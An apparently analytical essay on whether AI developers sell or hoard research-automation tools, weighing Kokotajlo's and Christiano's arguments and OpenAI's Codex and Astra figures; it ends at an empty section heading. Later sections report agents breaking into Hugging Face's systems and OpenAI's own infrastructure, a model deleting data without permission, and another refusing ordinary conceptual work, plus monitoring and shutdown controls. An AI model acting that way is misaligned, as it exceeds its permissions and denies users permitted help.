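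Developers behave as though their know-how is valuable. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged a similar drawback to disclosure when he published measurements of the company's training progress, in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic also believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, although it cannot see their figures.

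Unpublished methods and computing power for research together now seem a bigger obstacle than the cost of any single training run. SpaceX owns the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but built none of the eight record-setting models, which suggests that chips alone are not enough. The comparison is imperfect because a data centre's owner may not use all of it to train its own models.

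Matching an old frontier model is much easier than building a new one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At those rates, a firm with a hundredth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's present model in roughly 14 to 20 months. If the length of the tasks that the best models can complete keeps doubling every four months, the leader's models would by then handle tasks 11 to 32 times as long. Many firms could therefore supply research tools that are a year or two behind the best ones, even if only a few supplied the best.

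## Whether a leading developer gains more by selling or by keeping

If only a few developers can build the best research tools, outsiders can buy them only if one of those developers chooses to sell. Readers who took Drexler to be forecasting a market mostly assumed that one would, as happens with other software. A company with a good translation service sells it because customers want far more translation than the company does. But a company with a tool for speeding up AI research does AI research itself, and its likely customers include its competitors, so being ahead may be worth more to it than any price a rival would pay.

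### The value of a lead

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised the question of incentives in 2019 in comments on Shah's summary of Drexler's report. Drexler saw no compelling reason to build a self-transforming agent when services could do the same work. Dai replied that many people would want to build one quickly if it might let them take over the world before anyone else had prepared a defence. Dai also saw no great obstacle, since someone might connect a service that makes plans to another that carries them out. Shah thought Drexler would expect such an agent to be little more capable than the services inside it, but acknowledged that someone might attempt a takeover with the services alone.

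Dai was writing about agents, but the objection applies equally to research tools. Drexler valued a system by the work it does, and a tool that doubles research speed does the same work no matter who else has one. Dai also counted the advantage of having a capability that others lack, which an owner gives up by selling.

In the same year, Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, made a fuller case for keeping automated AI research in-house. He assumed that AI progress would be gradual and spread over many projects, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain the means to take over the world. He answered the usual objection, that one project would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, with a simple model in which each project makes discoveries, publishes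 or hoards them, and can use everything published plus its own hoard.

Suppose ten projects share 1,000 published discoveries. The leader has kept 50 more private, and each of the others has kept 30. The leader can then use 1,050 discoveries and each of the others can use only 1,030, even though those nine hold 270 private discoveries between them. If discoveries help projects make further discoveries, the leader's advantage grows.

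Advances that a developer keeps in-house can still get out through leaks, spying, or sales that make copying easy. Kokotajlo expected that leaks and spying would speed up much less than research, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions. He also thought a leader could avoid selling for years. DeepMind, for example, was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year, which its parent company covered.

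Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 30 discoveries that its rivals lack, and a rival gains 10 a month, the rival needs three months to catch up. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rival can catch up in nine days, and the leader needs 300 exclusive discoveries to stay three months ahead. A leader that takes 90% of its new ideas from published work will struggle to accumulate exclusive discoveries that fast. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such an acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

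The more progress depends on published work, the more the correction weakens the case for hoarding. Kokotajlo's 90% figure was only an example, and frontier developers now keep many of their methods secret. He still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of the acceleration would probably have enough of an advantage.

### Models that train their successors

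Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gave a more practical reason for keeping models in January 2025. OpenAI had recently released the reasoning model o1. Branwen argued that much of the point of such a model is to produce training data for the next one. The process has four steps:

1. The developer runs the model on a large number of hard problems, many times each.
2. It keeps the attempts that reach a correct answer and cuts out the dead ends.
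3. It trains a new model on the cleaned-up solutions, so that the new model finds good answers more directly.
4. It repeats the process, and eventually uses distillation to put most of the result into a smaller model that is cheap to run.

Outsiders might see only the small final model. Branwen compared them to Go players, who never saw the half-trained versions of DeepMind's AlphaZero. A chip that serves a customer cannot produce training data at the same time, and Branwen was mildly surprised that OpenAI had released o1-pro, its expensive version of o1, at all. The release also gave OpenAI little data, because it did not train on business customers' sessions unless they agreed.

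The argument is strongest where a program can check the answers. Other commenters asked where the feedback would come from in tasks such as summarising a book, and Branwen conceded that the method might give a single large improvement followed by ordinary progress. In AI research, a program can quickly check whether a new kernel is faster, but it takes much longer to find out whether a research direction was worth a year of work. A developer could therefore use this method to improve its automated engineers sooner than its automated research directors.

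OpenAI still sells reasoning models, so the strong version of the prediction, that developers would stop selling to customers, has not come true. A weaker version, that developers keep their best models in-house and sell smaller ones derived from them, is harder to test because outsiders would still see frequent releases, even though they would never use the best model.

### Sales as a source of computing power

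The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to Kokotajlo's model because companies trade. In the example of ten projects, the nine followers could license their private discoveries to one another. Each could then use up to 1,270 discoveries, more than the leader's 1,050. A leader that refused to trade would also have less money for chips and electricity. Christiano thought AI projects in 2019 traded little because they made little worth buying. Once their technology became valuable, he expected projects that traded to progress much faster than those that used it only in-house.

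Dai argued that if AI research grew to a tenth of world economic output, even Google could not pay for its share without earning money in the short term. Kokotajlo suggested that a government might tax the growing economy and give the money to a project that kept its secrets. He and Christiano agreed that a major country could more plausibly pull ahead than a company could.

Anthropic's finances show how much a leading developer now depends on customers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, about twelve years of revenue at that rate. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026), Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs.

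The company could survive without customers for a while, as Kokotajlo expected. It has $131 billion, enough to pay its recent computing bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter for more than three years. But that bill has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, with no sales, the money would run out in the fifth quarter. Investors might provide more, though most presumably bought shares expecting sales.

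OpenAI has relied more heavily on investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion. A developer can evidently lose over $20 billion in a year and keep operating. Still, OpenAI would have had to raise far more without its customers, and a large customer base helps attract investors.

Selling models and automating research can also be parts of the same plan. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", is the core of the company's business, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. On that reading, Anthropic sells today's models partly to pay for the computing power to automate its research.

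### How developers divide their computing power

The more a developer values research over current sales, the smaller the share of its computing power it would use to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly in 2025 between research and development, which includes training, and inference, which means running finished models for users.

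The balance was different in 2024, when Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and about $2 billion on inference. The $5 billion includes $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research. OpenAI had reported a research cost of $1 billion, with the expense spread over "multiple years", and Epoch AI reached $2 billion by assuming two years. The estimates rely on documents from September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The documents presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the share of all computing power that went to users was somewhat higher.

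The shift towards customers reduced research's share of OpenAI's computing but not the number of chips it had. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity was equivalent to 386,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips at the end of 2024 and about 1.74 million a year later. If chips were divided between research and customers in the same proportions as spending, research capacity roughly tripled, from about 280,000 H100 equivalents to 870,000. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget.

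A developer may split its compute evenly between training models and running them for reasons unrelated to its rivals. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that a developer should spend similar amounts on the two if it can trade one for the other. For example, it can train a smaller model for longer until it matches a larger one, and then save money on every answer. When OpenAI was producing about 36 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a year, a typical model was trained on the order of 10 trillion, and each training token cost about three times as much to process, so the two costs were already similar. This calculation leaves out experiments, which take most of the research budget.

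Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of OpenAI's 2024 research spending, or about a tenth, went to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest went to finding out what works. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. A developer therefore has a strong reason to keep its experimental results secret, even when it is willing to sell the resulting model.

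AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that computing power would shift back towards research as AI did more of that research. In its projection for 2027, the leading company devotes about 35% of its computing power to experiments, 20% to generating training data and 5–10% to running its AI researchers. Although the scenario is built around automated research, the company keeps selling to customers. They get around 20% of its computing power, an amount more than twenty times what they got in 2024.

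### Ordinary work as a larger market

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that AI companies overestimate the economic value of research. Private research and development added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute a similar amount to public research. The two account for about a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth in labour productivity. About half of that growth came from investment in equipment and other capital, and much of the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

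The US economy spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. A company that does research captures only part of the benefit, because other firms copy or build on its results. Erdil and Barnett concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI developers would earn more from systems that do ordinary office work than from systems that assist scientists.

AI research could be an exception, since better AI can do more research, and this feedback concerned Dai and Kokotajlo. Erdil and Barnett doubted that it would go far without more chips, because researchers need experiments as well as ideas. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value below 1 means that a shortage of either eventually holds back the whole process.

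Suppose AI research had the same elasticity, with labour and computing power equally important at the start. Even unlimited free labour would then raise the rate of progress on a fixed stock of chips by a factor of only

2<sup>0.7 / (1 − 0.7)</sup> ≈ 5

Tadepalli's formula, by contrast, has an elasticity of exactly 1 and no such ceiling. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so the factor of five only illustrates how a bottleneck could work. If there is such a bottleneck, a developer with excellent automated researchers will need money for chips even more, and it can get that money from customers.

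General-purpose models make it harder for a developer to sell ordinary work while keeping AI research in-house. The same model that repairs a company's software can help a rival AI developer debug a training run. To deny its rivals any help, the developer would have to give up the larger market for ordinary work or find a way to sell the model for everything except AI research.

Competition limits how much a developer gains by keeping a model in-house. According to Epoch AI, new frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year, and a company cannot easily keep a market advantage without improving its models. If a developer refuses to sell its current model, customers may buy a similar one elsewhere, in which case the developer loses the revenue without slowing its competitors.

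### The same model inside and outside

According to Mowshowitz's *AI #132 Part 2* (2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thought developers had no reason to build completely different models for themselves and for customers. He predicted that gaps in capability would come increasingly from safety restrictions on some versions of a model and from how much computing power each user could use for an answer. Mowshowitz found this plausible but could also imagine the opposite.

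Current practice partly supports Brundage. OpenAI uses the coding agents it sells for its own research. Sharing a model spreads the cost of training over both uses, and customers find faults that the developer would otherwise have to find. But Branwen's argument gives a reason to expect developers to use different models internally from those they sell, because a model too expensive to serve to millions of people may still be worth running to train a cheaper one. Brundage's view is therefore more convincing when the best model is also affordable to serve at that scale.

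Two users of the same model can get very different amounts of research out of it. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), an essay mainly about access for outside safety researchers, lists five possible causes of a gap between insiders and outsiders, from most to least severe in its estimate. A developer may never release its best model, release it late, block some uses, charge too much or limit use, or keep the means of further training to itself. Brundage's prediction was mostly about the middle of this list, but the essay expects the causes at the top to matter most. It says developers will more likely than not withhold superhuman AI researchers from general sale until they have achieved superintelligence.

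One commenter found this surprising, because developers need to sell better models to keep their revenue growing. The essay's author suggested that revenue might continue to rise as more people adopted existing models, that private demonstrations could satisfy investors, or that governments could provide funding. Another commenter pointed out that a developer could keep improving its smaller models by distillation and sell those. The author also gave roughly a 10% chance that the June 2026 generation of models would be the last on general sale. Anthropic and OpenAI have since started selling stronger models, though neither sells one close to a superhuman researcher.

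Dai suggested a compromise in a 2019 reply to Kokotajlo. A company can sell the results of a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, and can add controls to stop customers from using it for AI research. Dai thought this supported Kokotajlo's conclusion better than outright hoarding did, because the leader would earn money and keep its secrets.

Hiding the method does not prevent all copying. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay on a blog of the forecasting group AI Futures, says that rivals can benefit from a public model by using it to automate their own research or by distilling it, which means training on its outputs. The essay mentions that Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research.

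Such controls can also cost the seller money. In the discussion of *Model access for third-parties*, a researcher at Forethought reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable often refused to help with ordinary conceptual work, possibly because of filters meant for biology. A filter strict enough to hinder a rival laboratory may annoy many customers who don't do AI research.

### An illustrative model of the choice

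A simple model can show how these considerations trade off. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its main quantities. Suppose a tool multiplies its owner's research speed by *a*. If the owner keeps the tool, it works at speed *a* while its rivals work at speed 1. If the owner sells the tool, the speeds become:

- owner: *a*(1 + *g*)
- rivals: 1 + *f*(*a* − 1)

Here *f* is the fraction of the speed-up that buyers gain. It may be below 1 because they get an older or restricted version, or one that does not fit their own software. The quantity *g* is the further increase in the owner's speed that sales make possible, after allowing for the computing power the owner uses to serve customers.

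The amount of work by which the owner leads grows at the difference between the two speeds. That difference is *a* − 1 if the owner keeps the tool and *a*(1 + *g*) − 1 − *f*(*a* − 1) if it sells. Selling protects the lead only if

*g* > *f*(*a* − 1) / *a*

The table gives the threshold if buyers gain half the speed-up. The last column shows how much more computing power for research the sales would have to provide, using Tadepalli's assumption that research speed rises with the 0.45 power of computing power.

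| Speed-up from the tool (*a*) | Threshold for *g* | Extra research computing power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 0.05 | about 10% |
| 2 | 0.25 | about 64% |
| 10 | 0.45 | about 128% |

A small gain in revenue makes up for the help that selling a modest tool gives rivals. The required gain is much larger for a powerful tool, though it never exceeds *f*. The increases in the last column would be smaller if AI agents did most of the research labour, because extra chips would then provide more labour as well as more experiments.

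OpenAI's 2025 figures allow a very rough check on whether *g* is positive. Its plan to triple spending to $50 billion implies a 2025 computing budget of about $17 billion, of which around $8 billion went to serving customers and about $9 billion to research. Customers paid $13 billion, leaving about $5 billion after their computing but before staff, marketing and other costs. That is more than half of the research computing bill, so sales probably helped, but the figures don't show how much investors would have contributed if OpenAI had sold nothing.

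The threshold is much higher if the owner wants to protect its lead as measured in time, for the reason Kokotajlo overlooked at first. Suppose the owner and a rival start level, with *a* = 2, *f* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.25. After a year without sales, the owner has done work that would have taken 24 months at the old speed, and the rival has done 12 months' worth. With sales, the totals are 30 and 18. The gap is 12 months of work in both cases, but with sales the rival works at speed 1.5 and could do that work in eight months instead of twelve. Keeping the full twelve-month lead requires *g* > *f*(*a* − 1), which is 0.5 for a tool that doubles research speed and 4.5 for one that multiplies it by ten. No plausible sales revenue would raise the owner's speed that much, so an owner that measures its lead in time has good reason to keep a very powerful tool.

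A leading developer can lose less by selling if it lowers *f*, the share of its advantage that the sale gives away. For example, it can delay the sale, block the model's use for AI research, or forbid customers by contract to build competing models. Delay becomes more effective as progress speeds up. *Model access for third-parties* quotes a forecast in which the best internal tools speed up software research 2.8 times in June 2028 and 84 times in February 2029. Outsiders using models three months older get speed-ups of about 2 and 9 times. Selling after a three-month delay therefore gives away more than half of the advantage at the earlier date (*f* = 0.56) but only a tenth at the later one (*f* = 0.10). The dates are speculative, but under any forecast with fast enough acceleration, the same delay protects more of the advantage as time passes.

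If rivals can buy an equally good tool elsewhere, they work at 1 + *f*(*a* − 1) whatever the owner does, so any positive *g* favours selling, whether the owner measures its lead in work or in time. This is close to the situation for general-purpose models, since the leading developers' products have similar scores. Two leaders might both prefer that neither sold to the companies behind them, but each may fear that the other will sell and take the revenue. A company is under no such pressure to sell a tool that only it has, such as an unreleased system for designing training methods.

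The model does not treat profit as a goal in itself. Shareholders may accept a shorter lead in return for tens of billions of dollars a year, and a company whose customers depend on it may care little whether its research is nine or twelve months ahead.

It also omits safety, which can be a reason either to sell a model or to keep it in-house. A developer might hold back a model that could help people carry out cyberattacks, even if selling it would pay for a lot of research. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that long delays are also dangerous, because a few people inside a company may gain control of very powerful AI before anyone outside understands what it can do. The essay tentatively favours release, even though it expects release to help rivals.

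The model also leaves out law. In 2026 the US government used export controls to delay the release of Claude Fable and restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so for a time the developers could not sell these models freely. California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report on catastrophic risks before they publicly deploy a frontier model. Rules that apply at release make selling slower and more expensive. If they do not also restrict internal use, they can widen the gap between the models a developer uses and those it sells.

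## OpenAI's coding agents, sold to customers and used for its own research

OpenAI sells a coding agent called Codex to the public, and its own researchers use coding agents every day, but customers get only part of what the researchers have. The sale of Codex is therefore weaker evidence for the market reading of Drexler than it first appears, even though a company determined to keep research automation in-house would not sell the tool.

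### What Codex does and what it costs

Codex combines a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and see the results. If a user asks why a program crashes, the model reads the code, changes it and runs the tests, repeating this until the tests pass or it stops. A second model can review risky commands before Codex runs them. Codex can also give parts of a job to other agents, called subagents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a security test in which one job could use up to 64 subagents.

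The AI company Morph lists the plans on sale in autumn 2026. Astra is OpenAI's most capable line of models, and Sol and Luna are cheaper lines.

| Plan | Monthly price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | GPT-6 Luna, for quick tasks |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna, for light tasks |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Astra and cheaper models, with usage limits |
| Pro | $100 or $200 | Higher limits than Plus |

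Businesses can pay for what they use instead of a fixed fee per employee, and programmers can pay by the token through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets other software call its models. OpenRouter's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale on November 17 for $8 and $40, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

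Outsiders can therefore buy a strong research tool, and some of the buyers compete with OpenAI. The makers of Devin, another coding agent, say in a testimonial on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that they added the model to their product on the day it came out. Eight providers, including Amazon and Microsoft, sell access to GPT-6.2 Astra, but only OpenAI can make it.

Codex is specialised mainly in its harness. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* still listed GPT-5.3-Codex, a model adapted for coding, in the $20 plan. By autumn, Morph listed only general-purpose models for that plan. This fits Drexler's later view that general models can fill specialised roles.

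### The research intern and the automated researcher

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an AI research intern by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It announced on September 6, 2026 that it had reached its goal of building one. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We now have an AI research intern’* that Altman repeated the claim on September 29 at the company's conference for outside developers.

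OpenAI describes the "automated AI researcher" less precisely. It would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). The researcher's results would allow further rounds of improvement. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*).

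OpenAI did not say how often a system must succeed to count as an intern, or how much direction it may need. The intern seems to be a level of ability rather than a separate product. A summary of the same MIT Technology Review interview describes Codex as an early version of the automated researcher. Customers can already give Astra a well-defined research task in Codex, so OpenAI probably sells something close to the intern, though no product has that name.

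### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

OpenAI measured how much its researchers used agents by pricing the tokens at API rates. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

"Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The figures also miss some use, because the tools change quickly. Usage among the people who run experiments could therefore be higher than the median.

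The mean is certainly higher than the median. If a tenth of researchers use at least $7,000 a day and the next 40% use at least $600, the average across everyone is at least

0.1 × $7,000 + 0.4 × $600 = $940

even if the other half use nothing.

OpenAI also calculated that in mid-August its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays (about 25 hours) for every workday of human labour. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. As eWeek points out, the ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends six hours on a useless idea adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours finding a serious bug.

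The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates rose between January and July in several groups. But more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Even this figure may overstate the agents' abilities. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and researchers presumably choose tasks they expect an agent to manage.

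OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The company had much more computing power by then, so agents may explain only part of the increase. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than these measures suggest, as Amdahl's law implies.

One of the clearest changes is in technical support. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments. During 2026 attendance fell, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Its agents are evidently good at fixing its own research systems. In Drexler's terms this support is a service, but only people at OpenAI use it.

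### A year of agent use

At 250 working days a year, the median researcher's use comes to at least $150,000 at API prices, and the 90th percentile to $1.75 million. OpenAI did not report a comparable figure for customers. The most expensive Pro plan costs $2,400 a year, about 1.6% of the median researcher's total, but subscription fees are a poor substitute for usage figures because a subscriber may use far more computing power than the same money would buy through the API.

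A research company's budget is a more useful comparison. A well-funded laboratory could spend $150,000 a year on agents for each researcher, probably less than it pays the researcher. By this measure, outsiders can buy as much agent labour as OpenAI's median researcher uses.

Using its own models costs OpenAI less than it charges customers. At the rough 2025 ratio of $8 billion in computing costs to $13 billion in revenue, model use that sells for $600 costs OpenAI about $370. But if the same chips could have served paying customers, OpenAI gave up the full $600 in revenue.

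Agent labour is also a small part of the cost of research. If OpenAI had 1,000 researchers, each using $940 of agent labour a day at API prices, their agents would cost $235 million a year, about half a percent of the $50 billion the company plans to spend on computing in 2026. Even if the true total were several times higher, most of the spending would still go to experiments, training and serving customers.

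### What outsiders cannot buy

At least for a time, some OpenAI staff used a model that customers could not buy. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, reports that the company gave some staff access to a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access after the model misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

Customers also lack OpenAI's research data and internal systems. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%. A customer can use Astra to fix bugs in its own experiments but cannot see or learn from OpenAI's failed runs. In another test, the model writes kernels for OpenAI's hardware. That skill directly benefits OpenAI, but a customer with different chips benefits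 only if the skill carries over to those chips.

OpenAI also uses its staff's work to improve the product. Before releasing Astra, it took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past Codex sessions and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in a simulation. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. A company that only rents the model has no comparable way to test a new version before it goes on sale, though it benefits from the improvements.

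The largest difference between OpenAI and its customers is computing power for experiments. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 AI chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to the Axios article *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At $2 an hour for each chip, renting 100,000 would cost $4.8 million a day.

Some AI research needs far less. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent gets a single H100 chip and tries to make a small language model train faster. The score is the fraction of training time it saves:

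(baseline time − new time) / baseline time

The best human solution scores 72.38%, meaning it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline. An outsider could rent an H100 and set Astra to work on the same problem. But OpenAI cautions that success in such a small setup does not show an ability to design and run training at the frontier. A customer can therefore automate small experiments almost as well as OpenAI can, but cannot afford to check which results hold at large scale.

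Some of the gap comes from safety restrictions. OpenAI judged that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and exploit them without a person guiding each step. *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also warns that safety checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some long-running ones unrelated to security. OpenAI also monitors its own staff's use of Astra, so staff can face such interruptions too.

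### The release lag for Astra

OpenAI has not said when its staff first used Astra for research, but its announcements narrow down the date.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 20 to August 6 | OpenAI runs training experiments on Astra-class models, most of them to test new safety and security measures |
| August 7 | It announces that recent internal tests cannot rule out a critical level of cyber ability |
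| August 28 | It restarts a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| September 3 | A limited set of organisations gets GPT-6 Astra |
| September 4 | Business and Pro customers begin to get it |

*OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) gives the September 4 date. OpenAI had some version of Astra for up to 46 days before ordinary customers could buy it, counting from July 20. The lag was 28 days counting from August 7, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) called Astra an upcoming model.

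Neither date marks the start of ordinary use by staff, since training and testing a model is different from doing research with it. According to the system card, OpenAI required Astra models to pass alignment tests and undergo a period of restricted use before more of its staff could use them as coding agents. It seems to have introduced these steps around or after August 7. If so, most researchers had Astra for less than four weeks before customers did.

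A lag of 28 to 46 days is short but not trivial. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, OpenAI's newest model could handle tasks about 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as those the best model available to its customers could handle.

Safety work lengthened the lag between internal use and customer release. OpenAI wrote in September that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. The development delay also held up OpenAI's own researchers, so not all of the delay added to their lead over customers.

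The release of GPT-6 Astra only briefly closed the gap between the models OpenAI had and the ones it sold, because OpenAI was already training Astra's successors. GPT-6.2 Astra followed 75 days later. Customers get frequent improvements, but OpenAI has each new model for some time before they do.

### Where the computing power went when OpenAI restricted Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while attempting a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down a service that its training depended on, and later restored the service with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

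OpenAI's next restriction, on August 7, was narrower and allowed Astra to run only in more secure environments. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease.

These percentages also give the relative size of the two groups. If Astra-class models had *A* chips before the restriction and other models had *O*, then

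0.172 × *O* ≈ 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*

so *O* was about 2.9 times *A*. Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in these workloads before the restriction and about a tenth after it. The total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI evidently had other research ready for most of the chips. It concluded that computing power remains valuable when new controls restrict one use, and that researchers will find others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* likewise observed that restricting one model may redirect research rather than slow it. The contrast with July supports this, since the restrictions then covered the shared training systems and left much less room to move work elsewhere.

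This is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers want more computing power than they have. It doesn't show that research is worth more to the company than sales, because the analysis covers only reinforcement learning and doesn't show whether OpenAI could have moved the chips to customers within a week. It also doesn't show that the replacement work was as useful as the work on Astra. Researchers had presumably used the chips on Astra because they expected more from it.

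Even so, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the restrictions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A developer that keeps a powerful model for its own researchers therefore still faces delays and extra expense in using it safely.

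### The rules for moving a model from research to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into three stages, with a review before the model moves to the next.

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains the model in an isolated environment with no live internet access. A monitor stops the job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).
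2. **Internal deployment.** OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour when employees use it.
3. **External deployment.** OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misbehaviour on the scale of public use.

OpenAI had prepared for these rules in September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the risks of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it.

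OpenAI deploys a model internally before releasing it, so customers get it later than employees do. This lag lasts as long as the internal deployment, including the review before release. A faulty model may stay internal for months or never be released. OpenAI also reviews a new model before employees can use it, which delays its own use of the model and reduces its head start.

Using a tool internally can also help prepare it for sale. OpenAI based its monitoring system for Astra's customers on the one it had built for its employees. A delay between internal use and release is therefore weak evidence that a company wants to withhold a tool, unless the delay is much longer than testing requires.

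### Whether OpenAI will sell the automated researcher

OpenAI's September account of its research does not mention selling the automated researcher or keeping it in-house. It describes how automated research would benefit the public by producing better models, making advanced AI cheaper and helping with safety and security. OpenAI could deliver all of these benefits by selling the models the researcher helps build, without letting anyone else direct the researcher.

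At least one person involved in the measurements seems to expect the most important uses to stay inside AI companies. 机器之心's *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, cites an author as saying that, by default, recursive self-improvement would happen only inside a few frontier laboratories. The author was arguing for more openness about that work, not announcing a sales policy.

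OpenAI may also decide not to build the system on schedule. It wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that the benefits of automated research do not make rapid self-improvement a goal. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki called at the same time for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

So far OpenAI has sold its strongest coding models within weeks or months of first using them, and competition gives it a reason to continue. If the automated researcher is a better model running in Codex, OpenAI would give up the larger market for ordinary work by not selling it.

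OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests a less costly option: it sold the model widely but reserved advanced cybersecurity work for selected users. It could restrict frontier AI research in the same way, though this would be harder to enforce because much of AI research is ordinary programming. OpenAI's contracts already restrict customers from using its models' output to build competing models, but a contract is easier to break than a technical block.

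## Anthropic's Mythos models, used inside the company before a restricted release

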